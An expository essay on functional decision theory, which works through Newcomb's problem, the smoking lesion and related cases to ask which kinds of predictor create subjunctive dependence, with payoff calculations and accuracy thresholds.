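# Which kinds of prediction create subjunctive dependence

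## Newcomb's problem and the question about predictors

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. The field has long been divided between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). A CDT agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything she knows. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a rival to both. Functional decision theory (FDT) starts from the agent's decision procedure, which is the rule, treated as a mathematical function, that turns her beliefs and goals into a choice. An FDT agent picks the output of that procedure with the best expected outcome. When she compares outputs, she lets everything that depends on the output vary, and most of the difficulty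 is in saying what depends on it.

The three theories agree when an agent's act causes everything that correlates with it, as when she takes a $100 bill instead of a $1 bill. They disagree when someone has predicted her choice and acted on that prediction before she chooses.

### The two boxes

The standard case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing, and has since gone away. The predictor's forecasts of this kind have been right 99%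 of the time. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dollars here measure how much the agent values an outcome, so a rich person's indifference to the odd thousand does not come into it.

A predictor can be right 99% of the time without looking at anybody. If 99 people in 100 two-box, she can achieve this by forecasting two-boxing for everyone, and every one-boxer will open an empty box. In response to a point by the philosopher Isaac Levi, Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same assumption in their model of the problem, where a one-boxer has a 99% chance of a full box and a two-boxer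 has a 1% chance.

An EDT agent reasons that people who one-box nearly always get $1,000,000. She would be glad to learn that she was one of them, so she one-boxes. A CDT agent reasons that her choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. Either way, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more, so she two-boxes. An FDT agent asks what would follow from each answer her decision procedure could return. If it returned "one-box", the predictor would very probably have foreseen that and filled the box. If it returned "two-box", the box would very probably be empty. She one-boxes because the expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing. She does not think her act causes the earlier forecast, and Yudkowsky and Soares state explicitly that no signal passes from the act to the forecast.

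People have disagreed about the problem from the start. In his 1974 *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to solve it. Eighty-nine readers would take one box, 37 would take two, and the rest proposed to cheat or denied that the situation was possible. Among professional philosophers, by contrast, more favoured two boxes (39%) than one (31%) in a 2020 survey.

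Two-boxers know that they will probably end up with only $1,000. They usually argue that the predictor has set up a prize for irrational people, and that a rational person should not think less of herself for failing to win it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, however that person arrives at the choice. This answers the charge of unfairness well enough, but it does not address the two-boxer's main argument, which is an analogy.

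### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1980, an agent must decide whether to smoke. She lives in an imaginary world where smoking correlates with a fatal lung cancer but doesn't cause it. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also causes the cancer, which develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of everyone else. The agent can't detect the lesion or do anything about it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to her and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

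The payoffs have the same structure as in Newcomb's problem, with smoking in place of two-boxing and cancer in place of the empty box. The EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The CDT agent smokes because refraining would not remove the lesion. Most people side with the CDT agent here. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) treats the case as a textbook example of confounding, in which a shared cause produces a correlation, and describes it as relatively uncontroversial compared with Newcomb's problem.

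Nozick had made much the same point with a different story, which he retold in Gardner's column. A man knows that one of two men is his father. One of the two died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a scholarly temperament. The son would rather go to graduate school than play professional baseball. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should choose baseball because choosing scholarship would suggest that he has the gene. The son's choice of career will not change who his father was.

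The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if refraining from smoking is silly, then so is one-boxing. The same model describes both problems if we relabel the lesion as a predisposition to two-box and the cancer as an empty box. On their view, a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke, following CDT, or one-box and refrain, following EDT.

Nozick was a two-boxer of sorts, but he was careful about how much a parallel can prove. He wrote that nobody can force a decision in a hard case just by producing a similar case where the decision is easy, since whatever makes the first case hard might also be a reason to decide it differently. FDT relies on this possibility. An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion problem, so FDT's defenders need to explain how the two cases differ.

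Yudkowsky's first argument for distinguishing Newcomb's problem from the smoking problem uses a pair of contracts. Suppose a CDT agent can bind herself to one-box, with the contract taking effect before the predictor makes her forecast. Suppose she can also bind herself not to smoke, with the contract taking effect before the cancer spreads. She will sign the one-boxing contract, since signing makes a full box much more likely. She will turn down the no-smoking contract, since it would cost her $1,000 and leave her chance of cancer unchanged. So the cases differ in a way that matters to a decision, even for a causal theorist. The argument alone shows no more than this. Signing a contract before the forecast is a cause of the forecast, and some causal theorists say they can consistently want the contract beforehand and still take both boxes if nobody ever offered it to them.

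FDT attributes the difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem to the predictor's model of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares take the predictor to have built an accurate model of the agent and worked out what the agent will choose, while a lesion contains no model of anybody. When the FDT agent imagines her procedure returning "two-box", she therefore imagines the predictor's model returning "two-box" as well, and the box being empty as a result. When she imagines it returning "smoke", she has no reason to imagine different arteries. Her chance of cancer is *p* whether or not she smokes, and smoking brings her an extra $1,000.

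The smoking lesion is not a very good problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, then an agent who notices the craving already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. The philosopher Ellery Eells used this "tickle defence" to argue that an EDT agent can smoke too. Blocking the defence requires the odd assumption that the agent doesn't know her own desires. Also, in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not correlate. These objections weaken the case as an argument against EDT. They do less harm to its use in FDT as an example of something that correlates with an agent's choice but would have been the same had she chosen otherwise.

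### Subjunctive dependence

The name that Yudkowsky and Soares give to the relation between the agent's choice and the forecast is subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, they say, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. For an agent deciding what to do, this means that something subjunctively depends on her decision procedure if it would be different were the procedure's output different, whether or not her act causes it. (The two formulations sit less easily together when a predictor's model of the agent is only roughly right.)

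Their leading example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design and no wire joins them, but someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same. She can't be certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit, but that possibility only weakens the connection. Neither display causes the other. They agree because the sum has only one right answer and both calculators reliably compute it.

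Two calculators given the same problem will display the same answer even if they were developed independently. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic on their own. They use it to answer the objection that the match between any two calculators on Earth is indirectly causal, since both were shaped largely by the same history of arithmetic and engineering.

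Causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down whatever it displays. Her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because a different display would have produced a different note. Correlation alone does not create subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The two calculators' sums, unlike their colours, are subjunctively dependent because both depend on the same function.

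FDT uses subjunctive dependence where CDT uses causal dependence. A CDT agent imagines her act and its effects changing while the rest of the world stays the same. An FDT agent instead imagines a change in the output of her decision procedure and in everything that subjunctively depends on that output, again holding the rest fixed.

FDT asks the agent to suppose that her decision procedure returns a different output from the one it actually returns, which is mathematically impossible. If the procedure outputs "one-box" on a given input, it can no more output "two-box" on that input than 6288 + 1048 can equal 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and they consider this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They point out that mathematicians do something similar when they ask what would follow if an unproved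 conjecture were false, since for all they know its falsehood is a contradiction. They add that the agent needs only a small part of the general theory, the part that covers how this predictor's forecast would differ if her procedure had a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares represent an FDT agent's view of her situation as a diagram, with arrows running from a node for the output of her decision procedure to whatever depends on it. In Newcomb's problem the arrows lead to both her act and the forecast, while in the smoking lesion an arrow leads to her act but none leads to the cancer. A CDT agent can use the same diagram for both problems with the labels changed, since neither the forecast nor the cancer is an effect of what she does. The FDT agent needs two different diagrams, and her verdicts follow from the difference between them. But the theory takes the diagram as given, which makes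 it hard to apply. Statisticians have worked-out methods for discovering causal arrows from observation and experiment, but there is no such method for the arrows FDT uses. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

### What a forecast can be based on

Everyone knows why a working calculator's answers are right, but the usual version of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's record and leaves her method unspecified. Nozick suggested in Gardner's column that she might be a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brains, or God. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she builds a representation of the agent, in her head, on scratch paper or as a computer simulation, and bases her prediction on it.

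Neal describes a predictor who examines people briefly before they choose, measuring, say, their height, weight and head size, and who may also know their age, course grades and birthplace. He argues that ordinary statistical patterns in such data could make her accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, using only existing technology, but he thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts.

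*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper in defence of FDT, states that the forecasts of reliably good predictors depend "somehow or other" on the agent's decision function. But a few pages later it describes a predictor whose forecasts do not depend on it, and it concedes in a note that FDT's defenders need a more general theory of when a prediction depends on the agent's algorithm.

An agent who knows only that a predictor is right 99% of the time does not know which diagram to draw, because a predictor can be reliable for many reasons. Some make her forecast depend on the agent's decision procedure, as the displays of two calculators depend on the same sum. Others leave the forecast and the procedure merely correlated, like the colours of two pink calculators. The question is which reasons create the dependence.

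Some predictors simulate the agent or reason through the problem as she would. Their models may be excellent or barely better than a coin toss, and some predictors may be so much simpler than the agent that she can work out the forecast before choosing. Other predictors never look at the agent's reasoning. One might use a record of her past choices. Another might be a driver who finds her stranded in the desert and decides whether to rescue her by reading her face as she promises to pay him later. Another might know only her nationality, as in the kind of case the philosopher William MacAskill used to object to FDT, or only that she carries a certain gene. Nozick's scholar, who is unsure who his father is, would be easy to predict from his genes by someone who had seen his blood test and never met him.

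## A predictor who models the agent's decision procedure

Functional decision theory is most convincing when the predictor studies the agent, builds a model of how she decides, and predicts that she will do whatever the model does. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Newcomb's predictor works this way. If the agent is deterministic and the model is perfect, the agent and the model always make the same choice.

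### The graph and the formula

Yudkowsky and Soares give the FDT agent a graph for Newcomb's problem in which each node is a variable, with arrows pointing to it from whatever determines it.

| Node | What it stands for | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The output of the agent's decision procedure | The agent tries out each possible output in turn |
| Act | What she physically does | Procedure |
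| Accuracy | Whether the predictor gets this forecast right | Chance (99% right) |
| Forecast | What the predictor expects her to do | Procedure and Accuracy |
| Opaque box | Full or empty | Forecast |
| Payoff | The money she ends up with | Act and Opaque box |

A CDT agent's graph has almost the same shape as an FDT agent's. Where the FDT agent has her procedure's output, the CDT agent has a predisposition, which is a common cause of her act and the forecast. The two agents differ in which node they imagine changing. Both use "do", an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal reasoning. It sets one node to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest alone. The CDT agent applies it to her act, so the forecast stays the same because it is not downstream of the act. The FDT agent applies it to her procedure's output, so both the act and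 the forecast are recalculated.

The FDT formula is:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the act *a* that maximises E[*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)]

Here *P* is the agent's probabilities, *G* is the graph, *x* is what she has observed, *V* is the value of the outcome, and E stands for expected value. She supposes that her procedure, given these beliefs and observations, returns *a*, then recalculates everything downstream and finds the expected value. She does the same for every other act and takes the one with the highest expected value. The CDT formula instead has do(Act = *a*) on the right.

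FDT can appear on both sides of the formula without making it circular. The FDT on the right is only the name of a variable in the agent's model, standing for the answer on the left, which she has not yet worked out. She needs a label for her own procedure but does not need to know in advance what it returns. A 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves, so the self-reference is not a problem.

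With Newcomb's payoffs the calculation is short. If the procedure returns "one-box", the agent takes one box and the forecast is right 99% of the time, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.99:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If the procedure returns "two-box", the box is full only when the predictor has made a mistake:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent gets the same two figures by treating her act as evidence about the box. (For her, Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 instead of $990,000, which looks like a slip.)

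An FDT agent who has followed this reasoning can be almost sure that she will one-box, and so 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She still doesn't take the extra $1,000, because of how she works out what would happen if she took both boxes. She supposes that her procedure returned "two-box" and recalculates the forecast, rather than holding fixed her belief that the box is full, and concludes that the box would probably be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. We should then expect elliptic curves to have different properties too, because the theorem is connected to facts about them.

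The causal theorist will say that two-boxing still dominates, since it pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a claim of dominance always depends on what we choose to hold fixed. Two-boxing dominates if we hold the forecast fixed, but it leaves the agent worse off if we instead hold fixed the fact that the forecast nearly always matches her decision procedure. This seems right, but it does not favour FDT either. It leaves both sides without a neutral argument, and Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare how much money the agents end up with.

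When a predictor models the agent, some things can correlate with the agent's choice without depending on it. Suppose the agent has heard that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is honest and never wrong finds out whether the rumour is true. The predictor then sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and the agent will pay on getting the letter, or the house is infested and she will refuse. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house is sound. An FDT agent refuses, because her procedure's output affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is *p*, a procedure that pays loses an average of $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), while one that refuses loses an average of only $1,000,000 × *p*.

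Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, attributes the difference between the termite letter case and Newcomb's problem to what the predictor controls. Newcomb's predictor decides whether the agent gets the million, while the letter-writer only learns about the termites. In the graph, an arrow from the procedure to the forecast lets the procedure influence only the forecast and whatever the forecast affects.

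### The same function, or a forecast that would have differed

The whole calculation depends on the arrow from the procedure to the forecast, and an agent still needs that arrow if she changes the question. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who asks "What if I used a different decision procedure?" instead of "What if mine returned something else?" The first question sounds less paradoxical. But the predictor forecast the procedure she actually has, so she must also imagine every predictor of that procedure forecasting as if it behaved like the substitute. To do that, she still has to know which things in the world count as predictions of her procedure.

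Yudkowsky and Soares give two conditions for subjunctive dependence without distinguishing them. One is in their definition, which covers cases where "two physical systems are computing the same function". On this narrow reading, the prediction depends on the agent's procedure only if something on the predictor's side computes the function that the agent computes. They repeat the idea when they explain why a two-boxing agent should imagine an empty box, writing that her algorithm and the prediction depend on the same function.

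The other condition is broad, requiring only that the forecast would have been different had the procedure's output been different, however the predictor arrived at it. It is introduced through the example of the scribe in Paris, who does no arithmetic but copies a calculator's answer. Her note depends on that answer, "for if it output something different, she would write something different".

Newcomb's predictor does not quite meet the narrow condition, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less admit. They say she does not literally implement the agent's decision function but has an accurate representation of it, so that the agent has a "twin" in her mind. Presumably the twin computes the function. The predictor then fills the box according to what the twin does, which is much like the scribe's job. So the passages can be reconciled if the narrow reading requires only that something computes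 the agent's function at some stage in producing the forecast, and allows the other steps to be ordinary causation.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, draws a clearer distinction between a twin and a predictor. In his "twin dilemmas", two agents use the same decision function. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. A CDT agent defects against her twin because defecting gives her a higher payoff whatever the twin does, so both get 4. FDT agents cooperate and get 7 each. In predictive dilemmas, the two parties may decide in different ways, but the predictor's decision function takes the agent's as an input. Topper attributes the correlation between choice and prediction to this.

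Topper's account describes a predictor better than "computing the same function" does, because it covers both someone who simulates the agent and someone who reasons about the agent's source code without running it. But a predictor can take the function as an input without her forecast depending on the function's output. She might receive a complete description of the agent, ignore it and forecast two-boxing as she does for everybody. Or she might read the description closely and respond to something other than what the agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards exactly those agents who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. An agent who picks the same option for better reasons gets nothing. They consider this problem unfair because the reward depends on which procedure the agent has, and nothing this agent's procedure could output would earn it.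 For FDT's purposes, Topper's account needs the further condition that a different output would have meant a different forecast, which returns it to the broad reading.

We can't simply adopt the broad reading, because the scribe's case is too easy. The display causes the note, so everybody agrees that a different display would have meant a different note. In Newcomb's problem the choice doesn't cause the forecast, so we need some other reason to think the forecast would have differed. Ordinary counterfactual talk is too permissive to supply one. We might well say that if a woman with the smoking lesion had refrained from smoking, she would probably have been someone without the lesion. An FDT agent who accepted such claims would draw an arrow from her procedure to the cancer and give up smoking. The narrow reading explains why she should do neither, since a lesion computes nothing like her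 decision function. With the broad reading alone, we can only repeat that the lesion would have been the same, without explaining why.

### Simulations, short cuts and physical states

The two readings agree when the prediction comes from a full simulation. Barnett cites the philosopher David Lewis, who argued in 1979 that Newcomb's problem requires only some "potentially predictive process". One way to predict the agent's choice is to make a replica of her, put it in her situation and see whether it takes the $1,000. The replica computes the same function as the agent and would have behaved differently if that function had a different output. When the predictor is a replica, Newcomb's problem becomes the prisoner's dilemma against a twin.

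Barnett also argues in the other direction. If a replica's choice can serve as a prediction, he says, then a psychologist's reliable predictions can count as the choices of a twin, so a decision theory must treat predictors and simulations alike. That step is doubtful, because in his version of Newcomb's problem the psychologist may be working from a gene, a study of the agent's childhood or her answers to an inkblot test, and a gene is not a twin of the agent. When Barnett later explains why a predictor differs from an infestation of termites, he adds that the psychologist's prediction reflects the agent's decision procedure. His argument makes the equivalence plausible only for predictions that meet this condition.

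The readings give different results when the predictor reaches her prediction without simulating the agent. Suppose she learns that the agent follows FDT, works out that FDT recommends taking one box in this situation, and predicts "one-box". Yudkowsky and Soares expect good predictors to be able to do this, since anyone who can follow the FDT agent's argument can see its conclusion. But the agent's procedure takes all sorts of beliefs and goals and returns a choice, whereas the predictor's argument applies only to this situation. Compared over every possible input, they are different functions, so on the narrow reading the prediction does not create subjunctive dependence, even though it is a good one.

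If we compare the agent's decision procedure and the predictor's model of it on this one problem only, they match. But a rubber stamp that prints "one-box" on every form matches too, and nobody thinks the stamp depends on what the agent decides. The narrow reading therefore excludes too much or includes too much, depending on how finely we distinguish functions, which the definition does not specify.

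The broad reading easily excludes the stamp, which would have printed the same thing whatever the agent's procedure returned. It also seems to include the short cut. If FDT had recommended taking both boxes, a competent reasoner would not have concluded that it recommended taking one. This is uncertain because the supposition is logically impossible, and it is hard to know how far to carry it. Someone can round 6288 + 1048 to 6,300 + 1,000 and correctly report that the total is above 7,000. It is hard to say what would settle whether the rounded sum would also have been smaller if the exact sum had been 3159. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has the same difficulty with approximate models. It claims that the output of a decent but imperfect approximation should vary with the agent's own output, but it doesn't specify how close the approximation must be.

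A predictor might also work from physics, without any notion of decision procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such a predictor in their version of Death in Damascus. In a deterministic world, Death can predict people perfectly from a detailed observation of the world's past state, and he has already written in his book the city where he will collect the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. Surviving would be worth $1,000,000 to her, but whichever city she chooses will be the one in the book. An FDT agent treats the entry as depending on her decision, sees that she is doomed either way, and saves the $1,000 by staying. A CDT agent can't settle on a choice, because once she expects to stay, she thinks fleeing would save her, and once she expects to flee, she thinks staying would.

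If Death makes his forecast by calculating the movement of every particle in the agent's brain, his calculation contains a simulation of her brain, and the narrow reading still applies. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows that he may know nothing about how she thinks and simply look her up in an appointment book. It argues that so long as the book is reliable, its entry depends on her procedure "regardless of the means he employs". This stretches the broad reading a long way. Reliability can't be enough by itself, since the paper also says that an agent should see no dependence when a predictor goes only by the colour of her eyes. The book must have been filled in by some process that would have produced a different entry if she had decided differently.

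The problem can be posed without a forecaster. Suppose an agent will receive $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago, together with the laws of nature, implied that she would raise her hand now. Separately, she will receive $1,000 if she keeps it down. A CDT agent keeps her hand down because nothing she does can alter the universe of a minute ago. On the broad reading, an FDT agent raises it. If the world is deterministic, its earlier state and laws implied whatever her procedure now returns, so the million varies strictly with that output.

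On the narrow reading, the agent has no reason to raise her hand, because nothing was computing her answer a minute ago, unless her own brain had already started on it. This is a serious problem for that reading. Suppose that a minute ago somebody had calculated from the state of the universe whether she would raise her hand, and had put $1,000,000 in a box if she would. This would be Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and on both readings she should raise her hand. It would be strange if what she ought to do changed because nobody did the calculation, when the payout still depended on exactly the same fact.

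FDT can accept the case without making the whole past depend on the agent. The worry arises because in a deterministic world she could have acted differently only if the past had been different, and perhaps a past in which she refrains from smoking is one in which her arteries are healthy. Under FDT, however, she holds every particle fixed and supposes that her procedure returned a different output, so that the same physical state implied a different act. Any lesion she has is part of that state, so it stays fixed too. The supposition is impossible, but no more so than supposing that 6288 + 1048 has a different sum, and FDT was already committed to suppositions of that kind.

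True randomness breaks the dependence. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a variant of the Damascus problem that shows this, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* analyzes it, assuming that survival is worth $1,000 and travel to Aleppo is free. For $1 the agent can buy a truly random coin to choose her city. Death can predict that she will use the coin but not where it will send her. The coin gives her an even chance of survival, for an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Without it she is certain to die, so an FDT agent buys it. A CDT agent declines because she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so at least one city always looks worth $500 or more to her.

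### Pragmatic FDT

The philosopher William MacAskill has objected that there may be no fact of the matter about which function a physical device computes. Suppose a foreign calculator shows "–4" when someone enters 2 + 2. It may be getting the sum wrong, or it may come from a country where a dash marks positive numbers, and its circuits may not determine which. A recent variant called pragmatic FDT tries to avoid this question. It requires only that we can relabel the inputs and outputs of one process so that its behaviour matches the other's, whether or not the two really compute the same function. The foreign calculator meets this condition because removing the dash turns its answers into ours.

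The relabelling can be coarse, so that every way of picking up both boxes counts as "two-box", whichever hand the agent uses. It can also be partial, leaving out inputs that have no counterpart on the other side. A partial relabelling can cover the predictor who takes a short cut, because her reasoning need not match the agent's procedure for choosing a restaurant, as long as her "one-box" and "two-box" correspond to the agent's.

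A pragmatic FDT agent starts from the choices that CDT would make and looks for a mapping between her own input-output behaviour and that of something else in the world. A correlation counts in her decision only if she can build such a mapping, validate it and exploit it. She might validate it by reading the predictor's code, running tests, or relying on what she has been told about the situation. She can exploit it only if it lets her do better than an agent who made CDT's choices. Even an exact mapping to a perfect copy of her can fail this last test. For example, if two copies do best when both hunt a stag, and both would already do so under CDT, they gain nothing from the mapping. If she finds no usable mapping, she follows CDT.

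When a predictor simulates the agent, she maps her choice onto the simulation's and takes one box. She should also raise her hand if she is offered the million for doing so, because the terms of the offer supply the mapping. She can't map her choice onto the rubber stamp's output, because the stamp has only one.

The rule is useful, but it does not remove the difficulty about dependence. To validate a mapping between her choice and a forecast, the agent has to establish that the forecast would have been different if she were going to choose differently, which the broad reading already required. Pragmatic FDT makes this a question about evidence rather than about the nature of functions, which is probably an improvement, and it adds a default for cases where the evidence is insufficient. As a result, two agents facing the same predictor can both be right to act differently, because only one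 of them has read the predictor's code.

The agent's choice then depends largely on how much validation she needs. Suppose she knows only that the predictor has been right 99% of the time. If she must confirm the mapping before acting on it, she falls back on CDT and takes both boxes. If she may act on a mapping that is merely possible, she can weigh the two cases. One-boxing gains her $979,000 if the predictor models her and costs her $1,000 if the forecast is unrelated to her decision, so she should take one box if she thinks the chance that the predictor is modelling her is more than about 1 in 980.

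## How the verdict changes as accuracy falls

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a predictor's flawed model of an agent weakens the dependence between her choice and the forecast without eliminating it, and that the same is true when the agent behaves partly at random. They do not say how weak the dependence can become before an FDT agent should disregard it. In Newcomb's problem, she should take even a very weak dependence into account, mainly because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one.

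### The break-even point

Suppose the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the agent's procedure returns. An FDT agent then compares two expected payoffs:

One-boxing: *a* × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing always brings the $1,000, but it brings the million only when the predictor is wrong. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, one-boxing has the higher expected value when (2*a* − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, so *a* must be above 0.5005. At an accuracy of 0.51, one-boxing is worth $19,000 more on average.

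Some predictors are better at recognising one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse, so we need a condition that does not assume equal error rates. Let *d* be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if the agent's procedure returns "one-box", minus the probability that she forecasts one-boxing if it returns "two-box". By returning "one-box", the procedure raises the chance of a full box by *d* and gives up a certain $1,000. An FDT agent therefore one-boxes when

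*d* × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or, in other words, when *d* is above 0.001. If the error rates are equal, *d* is 2*a* − 1, so a predictor who is right 99% of the time has a *d* of 0.98.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, found the same threshold while asking when the rival theories of his day disagree. He averaged the agent's confidence that the predictor is right given that she takes the $1,000 and her confidence that it is right given that she leaves it. Under EDT, one-boxing has the higher expected value if this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the $1,000 divided by the value of the $1,000,000. When *r* is 0.001, the threshold is again 0.5005.

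The low threshold mattered to Lewis because he thought the easiest replica of a person to find is another person in the same predicament. For example, two prisoners in separate rooms might each be offered $1,000, and each would receive $1,000,000 if the other left his thousand. A prisoner who is 51% confident that the other will choose as he does, whichever choice he makes, already has a Newcomb problem with the other prisoner as his predictor. Lewis was a causal decision theorist, so he would still take the thousand however reliable the predictor was.

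Lewis's average can be high even when *d* is zero, because it depends on what the agent would believe on learning what she had done, which is what EDT uses. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, the average is 99%, but *d* is zero because the cancer does not depend on what the agent's procedure returns. EDT and CDT disagree in any case that passes Lewis's threshold, and FDT could agree with either.

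### Accuracy without dependence

Suppose 90% of people one-box and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. She is right 90% of the time, but her *d* is zero. Every opaque box is full, so an FDT agent who knows how she works takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Now suppose a different predictor tries to read each person's decision procedure but is right only 55% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Her *d* is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, a hundred times what FDT requires for one-boxing, so the agent should take only the opaque box.

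| Predictor | Accuracy if 90% of people one-box | *d* | Expected payoff from one-boxing | Expected payoff from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts "one-box" | 90% | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Reads the procedure, right 55% of the time | 55% | 0.10 | $550,000 | $451,000 |
| Spots every two-boxer but only 1 one-boxer in 100 | 10.9% | 0.01 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Models the procedure well but mixes up the labels | 1% | −0.98 | $10,000 | $991,000 |

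The predictor who mixes up the labels is wrong 99% of the time, but her forecasts depend on the agent's procedure as strongly as those of someone who is right 99% of the time. An FDT agent two-boxes because this dependence is reversed, so a procedure that two-boxes usually leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing and fill the opaque box. A CDT agent also two-boxes, for the usual reason that her choice can't causally affect what is already in the boxes.

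Accuracy also depends on which agents the predictor faces. If everyone began to two-box, the predictor who always forecasts one-boxing would go from 90% right to never right, though her method would be the same and her *d* would still be zero. This could happen if she faced only FDT agents who knew her method, since they would all take both boxes.

An EDT agent who knows this predictor's method would also two-box, because two-boxing is no evidence of an empty box when every box is full. Lewis's average gives the same result, since the predictor is right about 100% of one-boxers and 0% of two-boxers, which averages to 50%. Neal's requirement that a predictor be equally accurate for both groups also excludes her, though it would not exclude someone who predicted from nationality and happened to be equally accurate for both.

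Randomness on the agent's side can lower the predictor's accuracy without changing *d*. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that their results still hold with extra noise of this kind, for instance if a person's predisposition is imperfectly correlated with her act. If the agent does the opposite of what her procedure returned one time in ten, and the predictor is still 99% right about the procedure, the predictor is right about the act only 89.2% of the time. But *d* is still 0.98, and the advantage of returning "one-box" rises slightly, from $979,000 to $979,200, because someone whose procedure returns "one-box" sometimes picks up the extra $1,000 by accident.

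### A predictor who models only some people

Simulating everyone might take too much computation. Suppose a predictor perfectly simulates a randomly chosen share *m* of the people she meets and forecasts one-boxing for the rest. If the agent's procedure returns "one-box", she is certain to forecast one-boxing. If it returns "two-box", she forecasts one-boxing only if she hasn't simulated the agent, which has probability 1 − *m*. So *d* = *m*, and an FDT agent should one-box if the predictor simulates more than one person in a thousand. The result is the same if she tosses a coin for the rest or forecasts two-boxing for all of them, because a forecast that ignores the agent's procedure adds the same amount to both probabilities.

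If this predictor simulates 1% of people, in a population where 90% one-box, her accuracy is 90.1%. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $991,000. If she simulated nobody, her accuracy would be 90% and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. Her overall record is almost useless for telling whether she simulates anyone, because it would take hundreds of thousands of forecasts to distinguish 90.1% from 90%. Her record with two-boxers is much more informative. She catches 1% of them if she runs simulations and none if she doesn't, so if she does, at least one of a few hundred two-boxers would probably find an empty box.

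The agent must not know whether she is among the agents the predictor simulated. If she learns that it never simulated her, her own *d* is zero and she should take both boxes.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent who is unsure what kind of predictor she faces. In a comment on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Vaniver, an editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argued that an agent should ask whether the predictor is using features she can control. She one-boxes if she is convinced that it is, and two-boxes if she is convinced that it isn't. Most agents would not be convinced either way. Let *c* be an agent's credence that she faces a 99% accurate modelling predictor, and suppose that any other predictor would make the same forecast whatever her procedure returned. Her *d* is then 0.98 × *c*, and she should one-box if *c* is above about 0.1% (1 in 980), the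 same threshold as for the pragmatic agent who may act on a possible mapping. If the modelling predictor is right only 55% of the time, she needs a credence above 1%.

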